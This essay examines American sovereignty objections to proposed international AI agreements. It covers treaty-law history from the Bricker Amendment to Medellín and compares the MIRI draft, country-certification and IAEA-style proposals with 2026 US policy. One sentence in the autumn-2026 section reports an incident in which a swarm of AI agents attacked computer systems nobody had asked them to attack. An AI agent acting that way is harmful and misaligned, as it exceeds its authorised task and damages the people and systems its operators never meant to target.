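# American Sovereignty Objections and the Design of an International AI Agreement

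## What Americans mean when they object on grounds of sovereignty

Sovereignty objections are arguments that an international agreement would take away decisions that belong to the American people and their government. Americans raised them against the League of Nations in 1919 and in support of the Bricker Amendment, a failed 1950s proposal to limit the effect of treaties in American law. They later raised them against the International Criminal Court, the Law of the Sea Convention and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Americans now raise the same objections to proposals for an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence. Some of these proposals would cap the computation that a developer may use to train an AI system, send inspectors into data centers, and have an international body adjust the rules as the technology changes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),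 a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published one model agreement in November 2025 that aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans.

Two senators may both object to an international AI agreement on grounds of sovereignty but mean different things. One may think that the Constitution forbids it. The other may accept that it is lawful but not want to limit the country's freedom to act. A redraft that satisfies one of them may not address the other's objection.

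### Authority, autonomy and influence

In *The Sovereignty Wars* (Brookings, 2017), Stewart Patrick, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, distinguished three meanings of sovereignty. Authority is a state's exclusive and legitimate right to make rules; for the United States, it means that the Constitution is supreme and that Americans govern themselves under it. Autonomy is the ability to decide and act independently, at home and abroad. Influence is the practical ability to get the outcomes a country wants. A country can lose some of one without losing another. For example, a financial crisis that starts abroad leaves Congress with all its legal powers but gives the country less control over what happens to it.

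Patrick uses the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, as one example of trading autonomy for influence. By joining, the United States lost autonomy because it gave up an entire class of weapons. It gained influence over the spread of those weapons because other members accepted the same ban, which it could not have achieved alone. In his view, the United States kept its full authority, since it joined through its own constitutional procedure and can leave. Patrick calls such trades "sovereignty bargains" and wants the United States to make more of them, giving up autonomy but only rarely authority.

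Another of Patrick's examples is harder to classify. By his account, membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, obliges the United States to abide by the decisions of a board of governors on which it has a seat but no veto. Patrick counts this as lost autonomy. Someone who thinks that only elected Americans should make binding decisions would count it as lost authority, and no definition will settle which of them is right. Much of the dispute over AI proposals concerns cases like this.

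All three meanings already appeared in a March 1919 debate, recounted by Patrick, over the draft Covenant of the League of Nations. Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the Senate's Republicans, debated Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard. Lodge mostly feared that the League would limit America's freedom of action. Article 10 pledged members to defend one another's territory, and he asked whether American families were ready to send their sons to do it. He also thought the League might interfere with immigration, and with the tariff, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.

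Lowell answered the constitutional objection by noting that the Senate would have to consent to the Covenant and that practically every treaty limits something Congress could otherwise do. In response to the fear of outside control, he cited the rule that members had no duty to follow the advice of the League's Council unless the whole Council, including the American representative, agreed. On influence, he asked how long it would be before Zeppelins crossed the ocean to bomb American cities. He granted that the League should not control immigration or the tariff. The Senate rejected the treaty for good a year later.

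### The sovereigntist argument

People who make the constitutional version of the complaint are now called "new sovereigntists", a name that comes from a critic, the law professor Peter Spiro, and his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The New Sovereigntists* (2000). Spiro observed that the United States had joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the World Trade Organization but had rejected international regimes on arms control, the environment, war crimes and human rights. He attributed these refusals to a school of thought that considered the new international law vague and intrusive, considered the lawmaking process unaccountable, and held that the country could pick the rules that served it and reject the others.

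Some of the people he had in mind disliked the label but defended the position, arguing that international law gets its legitimacy from national consent and that a power to consent implies a power to refuse. The label stuck, and "sovereigntist" here means someone who holds that international bodies and rules should not bind American self-government without continuing American consent.

John Bolton, later ambassador to the United Nations and national security adviser, made the school's most combative case in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (2000). He divided the country into "Globalists" and "Americanists" and wrote that the Globalists had been advancing in fields from labor and health to military affairs, at the expense of popular sovereignty and the country's policy flexibility. Jeremy Rabkin, a law professor at George Mason University, made a more philosophical case in *Law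 Without Nations?* (2005). He argued that constitutional government requires a sovereign state because limits on power and guarantees of rights need institutions that can enforce them and that answer to a definite people. In his view, international bodies lack the means to enforce them and have no such people to answer to.

The strongest version of the democratic argument starts from voters' ability to replace a Congress that passes a bad law with one that can repeal it. That ability is much of the reason people who opposed the law should still obey it. When a treaty creates a body that can issue further rules, the Senate consents once to the body, but each later rule comes from officials whom Americans did not elect and cannot dismiss. Other governments, some of them dictatorships, also have a say in each rule. This is supranational decision power, meaning an international body's power to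 bind a state that did not agree to the particular decision. An American election can free the country from such a rule only by producing a government willing to leave the treaty. Bolton summarized the argument by saying that sharing institutions with other nations means "reducing our control over government", a remark the Center for American Progress quoted in order to dispute. Lodge had made the same complaint in Boston when he refused to submit the country to a vote of other nations with no recourse but to break a treaty.

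The objection would stand even if the international body were friendly to the United States and made better rules than Congress would. It does not rule out all treaties, because a fixed rule that senators have read and approved has the consent that a future rule lacks. In a 2016 newspaper column, excerpted in the Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *I'm a big fan of globalization*, Bolton wrote that international bodies take many forms and that it makes no sense to treat them interchangeably. He objected to associations of governments that behave as if they were governments. On that view, the design of an agreement matters a great deal.

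Patrick considers the fear of losing American authority overblown, because the United States has been very reluctant to give international bodies real powers and can always leave them. Sovereigntists can reply that influential people have wanted it to be less reluctant. The Hudson Institute's *Who makes the rules in a rules based liberal global order* cites Richard Haass, long the head of the Council on Foreign Relations, for the view that sovereignty "needs to become weaker". It also cites Robert Kagan, an adviser to John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign, as welcoming "pooled and diminished national sovereignty".

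The right to leave is the better of Patrick's two answers, but its value depends on the consequences of leaving, which he admits may be serious. For an AI agreement they could be very serious, because one major power's departure might restart the race that the agreement had stopped. The United States would then keep its legal authority to leave, but voters would have less real choice about whether to do so.

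Some also dispute whether influence belongs in the list at all. A review in the conservative magazine American Greatness (2018) read Patrick as telling sovereigntists not to worry too much about autonomy or even authority, because America most needs influence. Patrick's own wording is milder. He warns against "too great a defensiveness" where it loses the country a chance to shape events. But for a strict sovereigntist, influence is something a country may gain by giving up some of its sovereignty, and counting influence as sovereignty hides that loss.

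### How the United States gives its consent

If the objection is about consent, it matters who gives it. Under Article II of the Constitution, the president makes treaties with the Senate's advice and consent, which requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present. When all 100 are present, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate may also attach conditions to ratification, such as a reservation that declines a particular duty or an understanding that specifies how the United States interprets a clause. The president then decides whether to ratify on those terms.

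Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary statute, with a simple majority in each chamber. It approved NAFTA this way in 1993. The Senate vote was 61 to 38, short of the two-thirds majority a treaty requires.

A president can also conclude an executive agreement, using either the office's own constitutional powers or authority from an earlier treaty or statute. This is the quickest route and the least durable. Barack Obama brought the country into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Donald Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again in 2025. Sovereigntists also distrust this route the most because one person consents for the whole country, although the ease of leaving somewhat weakens their objection.

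The Arms Control and Disarmament Act bars the executive branch from obliging the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with further legislation from Congress. It is unsettled whether a cap on AI training would count as such a limit. As military use of AI grows, a president will find it harder to argue that a cap would not count.

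### The American position in 2026

As a candidate in 2016, Trump promised never to enter an agreement that reduced America's ability to control its own affairs. His second administration has applied that promise to AI, beginning with Vice President JD Vance's warning against regulation at the 2025 Paris AI summit.

In June 2026 two senior State Department officials made the sovereignty case to partner countries at the Pax Silica Summit, a Washington meeting on technology supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic growth, offered them "innovation sovereignty", according to an IANS report in Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He defined it as "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs", and contrasted it with some governments' wish to control every layer of their own technology supply. In Patrick's terms this is sovereignty as influence, and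 it barely involves legal authority. Deputy Secretary Christopher Landau addressed more directly who makes the rules, dismissing the "myth of AI global governance" developing in the United Nations and in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted.

The administration next took its case to the G20, the forum of major economies, which the United States chairs in 2026. Before a ministers' meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that this was an argument about procedure, because Washington was proposing no rules and asking others not to set up anything that could write them. Canada signaled that it would push for a balance between innovation and public safety.

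On September 2 the ministers endorsed the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. The G20's longer statement from the same day (2026) repeats this sentence and adds an aim to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks".

The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), quoted Secretary Howard Lutnick calling the outcome "a historic moment of unity", but the texts are more modest. Neither text contains a promise not to create an oversight body, and the *Principles* favor voluntary international cooperation and a role for international standards. The United States got its general principle in nonbinding language, but not the specific pledge it had asked for. The leaders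 could still go further at their Miami summit, but as of early December it has not taken place. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA: The Miami Summit* (2026) gives its dates as December 14 and 15.

Trump was blunter at the UN General Assembly on September 22, where he dismissed international supervision of AI as a "globalist scheme" that his country "totally rejects", as AFP reported in The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026). He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. He also announced that his government would now call the technology "super intelligence", which could confuse readers of treaty drafts, where the term means something far beyond present systems. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China signed the call.

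On November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, Trump conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

That last sentence contains two objections. "Globalist" is a complaint about who decides, which Bolton and Rabkin developed. "Stifle" is a complaint about what they might decide, and it would apply equally to a strict law passed by Congress. According to the newspaper, Trump's reason was fear of falling behind in the race with China, which is about American power and hardly about self-government. A treaty that had each side's own agencies check compliance, with no international regulator, might answer the complaint about who decides. It would not address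 the complaint about what they decide, and changing the voting rules or inspection procedures could not help much either.

Some in Congress do want an AI treaty. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, has called for one, and his call was also labeled "globalist." The label is crude because it fits a treaty with a powerful inspectorate and a treaty with none equally well. It may still be politically effective whatever the treaty contains, which is a reason to assess an objection's legal merits separately from its influence in the Senate.

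Four questions therefore apply to each feature of a proposed agreement: what triggers the objection, whether the objection is legally correct, which design would answer it, and how much that design would weaken verification or effectiveness. In the League debate, for example, the trigger was a council of foreign governments that might direct American policy. Lowell had the stronger legal argument, because the Council could mostly only advise. The unanimity rule protected the United States, but it also allowed any other Council member to block a decision.

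## What the proposed AI agreements would require of the United States

The Senate has no AI treaty before it, so for now the sovereignty objections apply to proposals, which differ widely in what they would require of the United States. Under the most demanding one, certain training runs in American data centers would need approval from Chinese officials. Under a milder one, the United States would license its own companies, and an international body would check only whether American regulation met a common standard.

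### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote out the MIRI draft article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades, because they think nobody yet knows how to make it safe. They call their numbers best guesses and expect governments to spread the provisions over several agreements.

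Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Any unauthorized development that broke the training limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that a company intended to build it.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could act only when both agreed. The council would set policy and a budget funded by its members, and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, check training runs and decide which research to restrict. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions, and the two together could amend the agreement.

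The draft makes one exception to joint control. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training limits, the size at which a chip cluster must be monitored, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The draft leaves unclear whether one government could veto it sooner.

A companion text would give the United States much less control. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same purpose, but its council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, would each have a permanent seat, and the other ten seats would go to elected members from different regions. Most decisions would need only a majority, so the other members could outvote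 the United States.

#### Training runs

The MIRI draft would ban any training run above a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, it would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the amount of computation developers were already using to train models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. American companies could keep running their existing models but could not train successors on that scale. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

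Suppose an American company wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. Before training began, the US government would have to report the run, including all the training code and data, to the technical body. The body's staff would get supervised access to the data, with safeguards against copying. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data center, would then have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes. They would also check that the code used only techniques from an approved list.

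Once training began, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. American inspectors could likewise block a run of this size in China or any other member country.

#### Chips and data centers

A training limit is easy to evade if nobody knows where the chips are. The United States would therefore have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 data-center chips and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that they could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so a developer could not easily break the ban with an undeclared cluster of that size.

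The U.S. government would give the technical body a register of these clusters, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving AI chips, even within the country, would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely.

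Monitoring inside the declared facilities would be continuous. The technical body could choose among resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use, and repeat runs of a declared computation to see whether the results match. It could also require devices that let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. If the technical body could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to power them down. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often, but they would not be exempt.

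Under the draft, the technical body would also coordinate monitoring of AI chip production, and the council could limit how many chips the world makes each year. As written, any sale of equipment for making AI chips, even within a country, would need the consent of both council members, so an American company would need Beijing's agreement to sell such equipment to an American chip factory.

#### Research, inspections and force

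Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, which would steadily weaken a fixed cap. They would therefore restrict research into more capable or efficient general-purpose AI, training methods that spread the work over many sites, and better AI chips. For prohibited topics, members would have to end research, funding, teaching and publication. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

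To enforce the limits on research, the United States would need an agency that kept in touch with researchers working near the restricted topics and could impose penalties, with new legislation where necessary. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in each other's countries and place auditors in organizations they considered high-risk. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers, and a nondisclosure agreement could not stop an employee from reporting a violation.

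For suspected secret sites, the draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a place where another state suspects a violation. Any member could request one, but both council members would have to approve it, so the United States could block an inspection on its own soil. If it agreed, it would have to give access within 24 hours. It would also have a say in choosing the inspectors, and no country could receive more than 20 of these inspections a year.

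The United States and China would also each keep their own verification effort, using satellites and other intelligence. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. China would therefore receive the register of American chip clusters and the reports on American training runs, and the United States would receive the same information about China.

The most far-reaching article covers the use of force. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb another state's hardware if there were credible evidence that the state, whether a member or not, was using it to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack of this kind as a provocation and not to retaliate. The United States would have a basis in the treaty for such attacks, but would also have to accept that other members could attack its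 own hardware on the same terms.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and might expose sensitive information. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up from there.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Under the plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023), American companies would answer to American regulators. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that had written them into law and could enforce them. It would not certify companies or individual models.

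The plan is modeled on civil aviation oversight. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to individual countries. If a country falls short, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar its airlines from flying to the United States. Under the plan, certified countries would refuse to import products that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

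The main duty of the United States would be to regulate AI. In the example that Trager and colleagues give, each country would license models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, companies that train with large amounts of computation, and data centers with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. A developer would describe its training procedure, data and hardware to its own government before starting to train. The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, whereas in Trager and colleagues' example a company would need an American license to exceed that threshold.

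The organization's own staff would monitor companies only where a government asked for the service, which would mostly suit countries too small to build a regulator. Trager and colleagues proposed this limit partly out of concern for national sovereignty and partly because international staff who examined the most advanced laboratories would probably learn their technical secrets, which could then spread. The plan does not cover AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

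The proposal leaves open who would sit on the governing board. One option is to reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. The proposal also suggests that the arrangement could work without a treaty giving the organization special powers, because countries would comply to keep their access to markets. The United States would then be legally free to ignore a new standard, but American companies might lose foreign customers if it did. In a stricter version, a country could be certified only if it had written the trade restrictions into its own law.

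### An IAEA for AI, built in stages

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centers more directly, but only after years of preparation. Government institutes would begin by testing new models and sharing their methods. Governments would then agree on common safeguards at the international AI summits. After that, the agency would check compliance, first by comparing companies' conduct with their published safety policies, and later through remote checks that would not reveal the content of a computation.

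Visits to data centers would come last. Belfield points out that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its model inspection arrangement. He would limit visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors might examine a few randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring.

The United States would require companies to report their largest training runs in advance, and regulators might eventually have to approve both the runs and the release of the finished models. The threshold would start at about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, and rise over time. Belfield's plan built on an executive order by President Biden that required such reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the reporting requirement would need a new legal basis.

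A second agreement would pressure countries to join. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's safeguards, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards. The United States already restricts chip exports on its own authority. Under this agreement, it would also have to refuse sales to countries that didn't meet the safeguards, even if it wanted to sell. Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely, whereas the MIRI draft depends on China's membership.

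### Proposals from the autumn of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he cited an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to do this, and he wants governments to require it of its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify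 compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that Washington should pursue safety coordination with China but keep its export controls. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would normally allow sales of AI chips between members, including China. Amodei also outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Congress would impose these duties on American companies without needing any foreign government's agreement.

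The Trump administration rejects global regulation but has accepted a small part of what the proposed agreements would require. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that encourages companies to take steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

The September 21 call by leaders of more than 20 countries went further by asking for binding measures. Whether such measures would work depends partly on whether anyone could check compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can verify. If they are right, an agreement would not have to rely on a compute cap alone.

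The table compares the MIRI draft with the two proposals for an international agency, feature by feature.

| Feature | MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues | Certification of countries, by Trager and colleagues | IAEA for AI, by Belfield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who inspects | American and Chinese inspectors, with the technical body | National regulators inspect companies; the organization audits countries | National regulators, and later the agency |
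| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | A governing board, membership still open | Governments at summits, and later the agency |
| Who licenses | American and Chinese inspectors approve each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | National regulators | National regulators |
| What is capped | Training at 10^24 FLOP; undeclared clusters at 16 H100-equivalents; some research | No fixed cap; licenses above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP | No fixed cap; extra scrutiny above about 10^26 FLOP |
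| What is read | Training code and data, unfinished models, chip use | National laws and enforcement; company details go to the home regulator | Company safety policies, remote signals from chips, signs of tampering |
| Who can change the rules | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto; both governments together for amendments | The organization, working with regulators and companies | Governments at summits, and later the agency |

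## Whether a treaty can override the Constitution

The MIRI draft would require its members to stop the publication and teaching of some AI research. If Congress enacted such a ban on its own, researchers would challenge it under the First Amendment. Putting the ban in a treaty would not defeat that challenge, because the Supreme Court said in 1957 that a treaty does not rank above the Constitution. Some American critics of treaties have long feared that it might. They have a better argument about the states, since a treaty can displace state law and may let Congress pass laws that it otherwise could not. Both arguments featured in the fight over the Bricker Amendment in the 1950s, and people still confuse them.

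### The Supremacy Clause and the migratory birds

The confusion began with the wording of Article VI of the Constitution. Its Supremacy Clause names three kinds of "supreme Law of the Land": the Constitution, federal laws made "in Pursuance thereof", and treaties made "under the Authority of the United States". State judges must follow all three, even when their own state's law conflicts. Because the words "in Pursuance thereof" apply only to federal laws, a reader could conclude that a treaty needs just the right signatures and votes to qualify.

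The framers had a more practical reason for the difference, as Herbert Brownell, President Eisenhower's attorney general, explained to senators in April 1953. They wanted the clause to cover treaties older than the Constitution, above all the 1783 peace treaty with Britain, which several states were resisting. A clause limited to treaties made in pursuance of the new Constitution would have excluded that treaty. In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796), the Supreme Court held that the peace treaty overrode a Virginia law that had canceled wartime debts to British creditors.

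*Missouri v. Holland* (1920) revived the more alarming reading. Congress had passed a law in 1913 to protect migratory birds, but two federal district courts struck it down because they thought the Constitution left hunting to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, which handled Canada's foreign relations, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing the law. The Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two, reasoning that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass the legislation needed to carry it out, even if it could not have done so without the treaty.

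Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, added that it was "open to question" whether the authority of the United States meant more than "the formal acts prescribed to make the convention". As Brownell pointed out, Holmes immediately said that the treaty power had limits, though the first remark alone suggests that a president and two thirds of the senators could agree to anything. Holmes also noted that the bird treaty broke no express prohibition in the Constitution. Missouri had relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Nobody in the case had lost freedom of speech or any other individual right.

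### Holman, Fujii and the postwar treaties

The case became a political issue after 1945, when the United Nations began drafting treaties about how governments treat their own people. Frank Holman, a Seattle lawyer who led the American Bar Association in the late 1940s, campaigned against them. He warned that under the Genocide Convention, a white driver who accidentally killed a Black child could be tried in The Hague. He was wrong, because the convention covers only acts intended to destroy a group.

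Southern senators had a more realistic worry. CFR's *TWE Remembers*, a history of the amendment fight, recounts warnings that human rights treaties would force the United States to end segregation. Under *Missouri v. Holland*, such a treaty might have supported a civil rights law that the courts of the time would otherwise have rejected. The legal argument was respectable, even though many people made it to protect segregation.

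A California case seemed to prove Holman right. Sei Fujii, a Japanese immigrant, had bought land in Los Angeles, but a state law barred him from owning it because federal law did not then allow Japanese immigrants to become citizens. In 1950 a state appeals court ruled that the land law could not be enforced because it conflicted with the UN Charter, which commits members to promote human rights without distinction of race. If judges could block a state law because of such a general promise, many other state laws were at risk.

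The California Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in 1952. It held that the drafters of the Charter had not meant these provisions to apply directly in court, so the provisions did not displace state law. But the court struck down the land law under the Fourteenth Amendment, and Fujii kept his land.

The court was applying a distinction that goes back to Chief Justice John Marshall. In an 1829 opinion quoted in Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land*, he described a treaty as "a contract between two nations, not a legislative act". Some treaties nevertheless contain rules that courts can apply directly, as the peace treaty with Britain did. Lawyers call these treaties self-executing. Other treaties promise that the government will act, and have no effect in court until Congress passes implementing legislation.

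### What the Bricker Amendment would have changed

Senator John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, proposed the first version of his amendment in 1951. The law journal article *Bricker Amendment* (1954) reprints the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in June 1953. Its first clause provided that a treaty provision that conflicted with the Constitution "shall not be of any force or effect". The second, which became known as the "which" clause, provided that a treaty would become domestic law "only through legislation which would be valid in the absence of treaty". The third let Congress regulate executive agreements and put them under the same limits as treaties. Senators had reason to worry about these agreements, because in 1937 and 1942 the Supreme Court had let Franklin Roosevelt's agreement with the Soviet Union, which the Senate had never approved, override New York law.

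The first clause would have changed nothing. Brownell cited a series of Supreme Court decisions to show that treaties were already subject to the Constitution, including one from the 1870s holding that a treaty "cannot change the Constitution". *Bricker Amendment* adds that the Constitution does not expressly declare unconstitutional acts of Congress void either, and nobody had suggested amending it to do so.

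Under the "which" clause, no treaty could have taken effect in American courts without an act of Congress. Congress could have carried out a treaty only by using powers it already had, which would have overturned *Missouri v. Holland*. To carry out a treaty on any other subject, the federal government would have depended on the states. In July 1953, for example, the Senate approved eight commercial treaties with countries including Japan, Italy and West Germany, which gave each side's citizens rights in the other's territory. According to *Bricker Amendment*, these provisions would have needed legislation from each of the 48 states, and any state could have repealed its law later.

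Eisenhower thought the amendment would cripple American diplomacy. In January 1954 he wrote to William Knowland, the Senate majority leader, that passing it would signal that the United States intended to "withdraw from its leadership in world affairs". But he did not object to the principle of the first clause. The Charlotte News reported that he was still willing to accept a compromise making clear that no treaty could violate the Constitution.

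The Senate readily accepted that principle too. In February it voted 62 to 20 to require executive agreements, as well as treaties, to conform to the Constitution, The Charlotte News reported. On February 26, Bricker moved to restore much of his original measure and lost by 50 votes to 42. Senators then voted 61 to 30 to replace the text with a substitute by Walter George, a Georgia Democrat. On the final vote, 60 of the 91 senators voting supported George's substitute, one short of the two-thirds majority needed to send it to the House. CFR recounts that aides to Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader, had to search for Harley Kilgore of West Virginia, who arrived just in time to cast the last vote against it.

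George's substitute, the version that nearly passed, contained only part of Bricker's program and was mainly a restraint on presidents who bypass Congress. It had no "which" clause. It would have voided any international agreement that conflicted with the Constitution and required an act of Congress before an executive agreement could become domestic law. Treaties approved by the Senate would have kept their existing effect, and *Missouri v. Holland* would have stood. A president who concluded an AI agreement alone would provoke the same objection to bypassing Congress.

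### What the courts have decided since

The Supreme Court answered the Bill of Rights question in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American sergeant, on an air base in England. An executive agreement with Britain allowed American military courts to try such cases, and a court-martial convicted her without a civilian jury. The Court overturned the conviction. Justice Hugo Black wrote that constitutional prohibitions "cannot be nullified by the Executive or by the Executive and the Senate combined". He explained the wording of the Supremacy Clause with the same history Brownell had given.

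Only three other justices joined Black's opinion, but a majority of the Court later applied the same rule. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Court struck down a Washington, D.C., ban on signs criticizing a foreign government near its embassy, although defenders of the ban argued that it helped the United States meet its treaty duty to protect diplomats.

A treaty cannot cancel the Bill of Rights. Under an AI treaty, the Fourth Amendment would still apply to a search of a data center, and the First Amendment would still apply to a ban on publishing research.

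Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law. If a treaty conflicts with a statute, American courts generally apply whichever came later. Louisiana State University's Medical and Public Health Law Site reproduces a list of cases on this rule, including a 1910 Supreme Court decision holding that a later act of Congress "must be respected and enforced" despite an earlier treaty. A future Congress could repeal a treaty's compute cap in domestic law even if the president had not withdrawn from the treaty.

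Neither rule releases the United States from its promise to other countries, so it can remain bound by a treaty that its own courts will not enforce, as happened in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, as a treaty required. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and about fifty others. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. The majority accepted that the United States had an international duty to obey the ruling. But they held that the relevant treaties were not self-executing, and that a president could not turn them into domestic law without Congress. Congress passed no such law, and Texas executed Medellín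 in August 2008.

The case should reassure a sovereigntist, since an international body's order to an American AI company would have no force in an American court unless a self-executing treaty or a statute gave it that force. A Chinese negotiator would find this less comforting, because American courts might not enforce the body's orders against American companies.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned the other half of the Bricker argument, federal power over the states. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, had spread toxic chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices voted to reverse her conviction, but six did so by reading the law narrowly. They saw no clear sign that Congress had meant it to cover an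 ordinary local assault, so they did not need to reconsider *Missouri v. Holland*.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Clarence Thomas, would have gone further. He argued that a treaty gives Congress no legislative power it would otherwise lack. That rule would do much of what the "which" clause would have done, and a future Court could adopt it without a constitutional amendment.

Such a ruling would probably make little difference to an AI agreement. Since the 1930s the Supreme Court has read Congress's power over interstate commerce far more broadly than the judges who struck down the 1913 bird law did. Chip sales, large data centers and commercial AI training easily qualify as interstate commerce, so Congress could license or cap them without a treaty. Only marginal cases are uncertain. For example, Congress cannot normally order state officials to run a federal program, and the Supreme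 Court has not decided whether a treaty could change that. An AI agreement could avoid the problem by relying on federal officials.

### State AI laws and the preemption dispute

The old objection is partly correct, because a treaty can displace state law. This matters more now that states have been regulating AI while Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from January 1, 2027.

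Most proposed agreements would not conflict directly with these laws. A company could obey a compute cap and still publish a safety framework. Conflict is most likely over confidentiality. If an agreement promised to keep reports to an international body confidential, it would override a state law that required a company to publish the same information.

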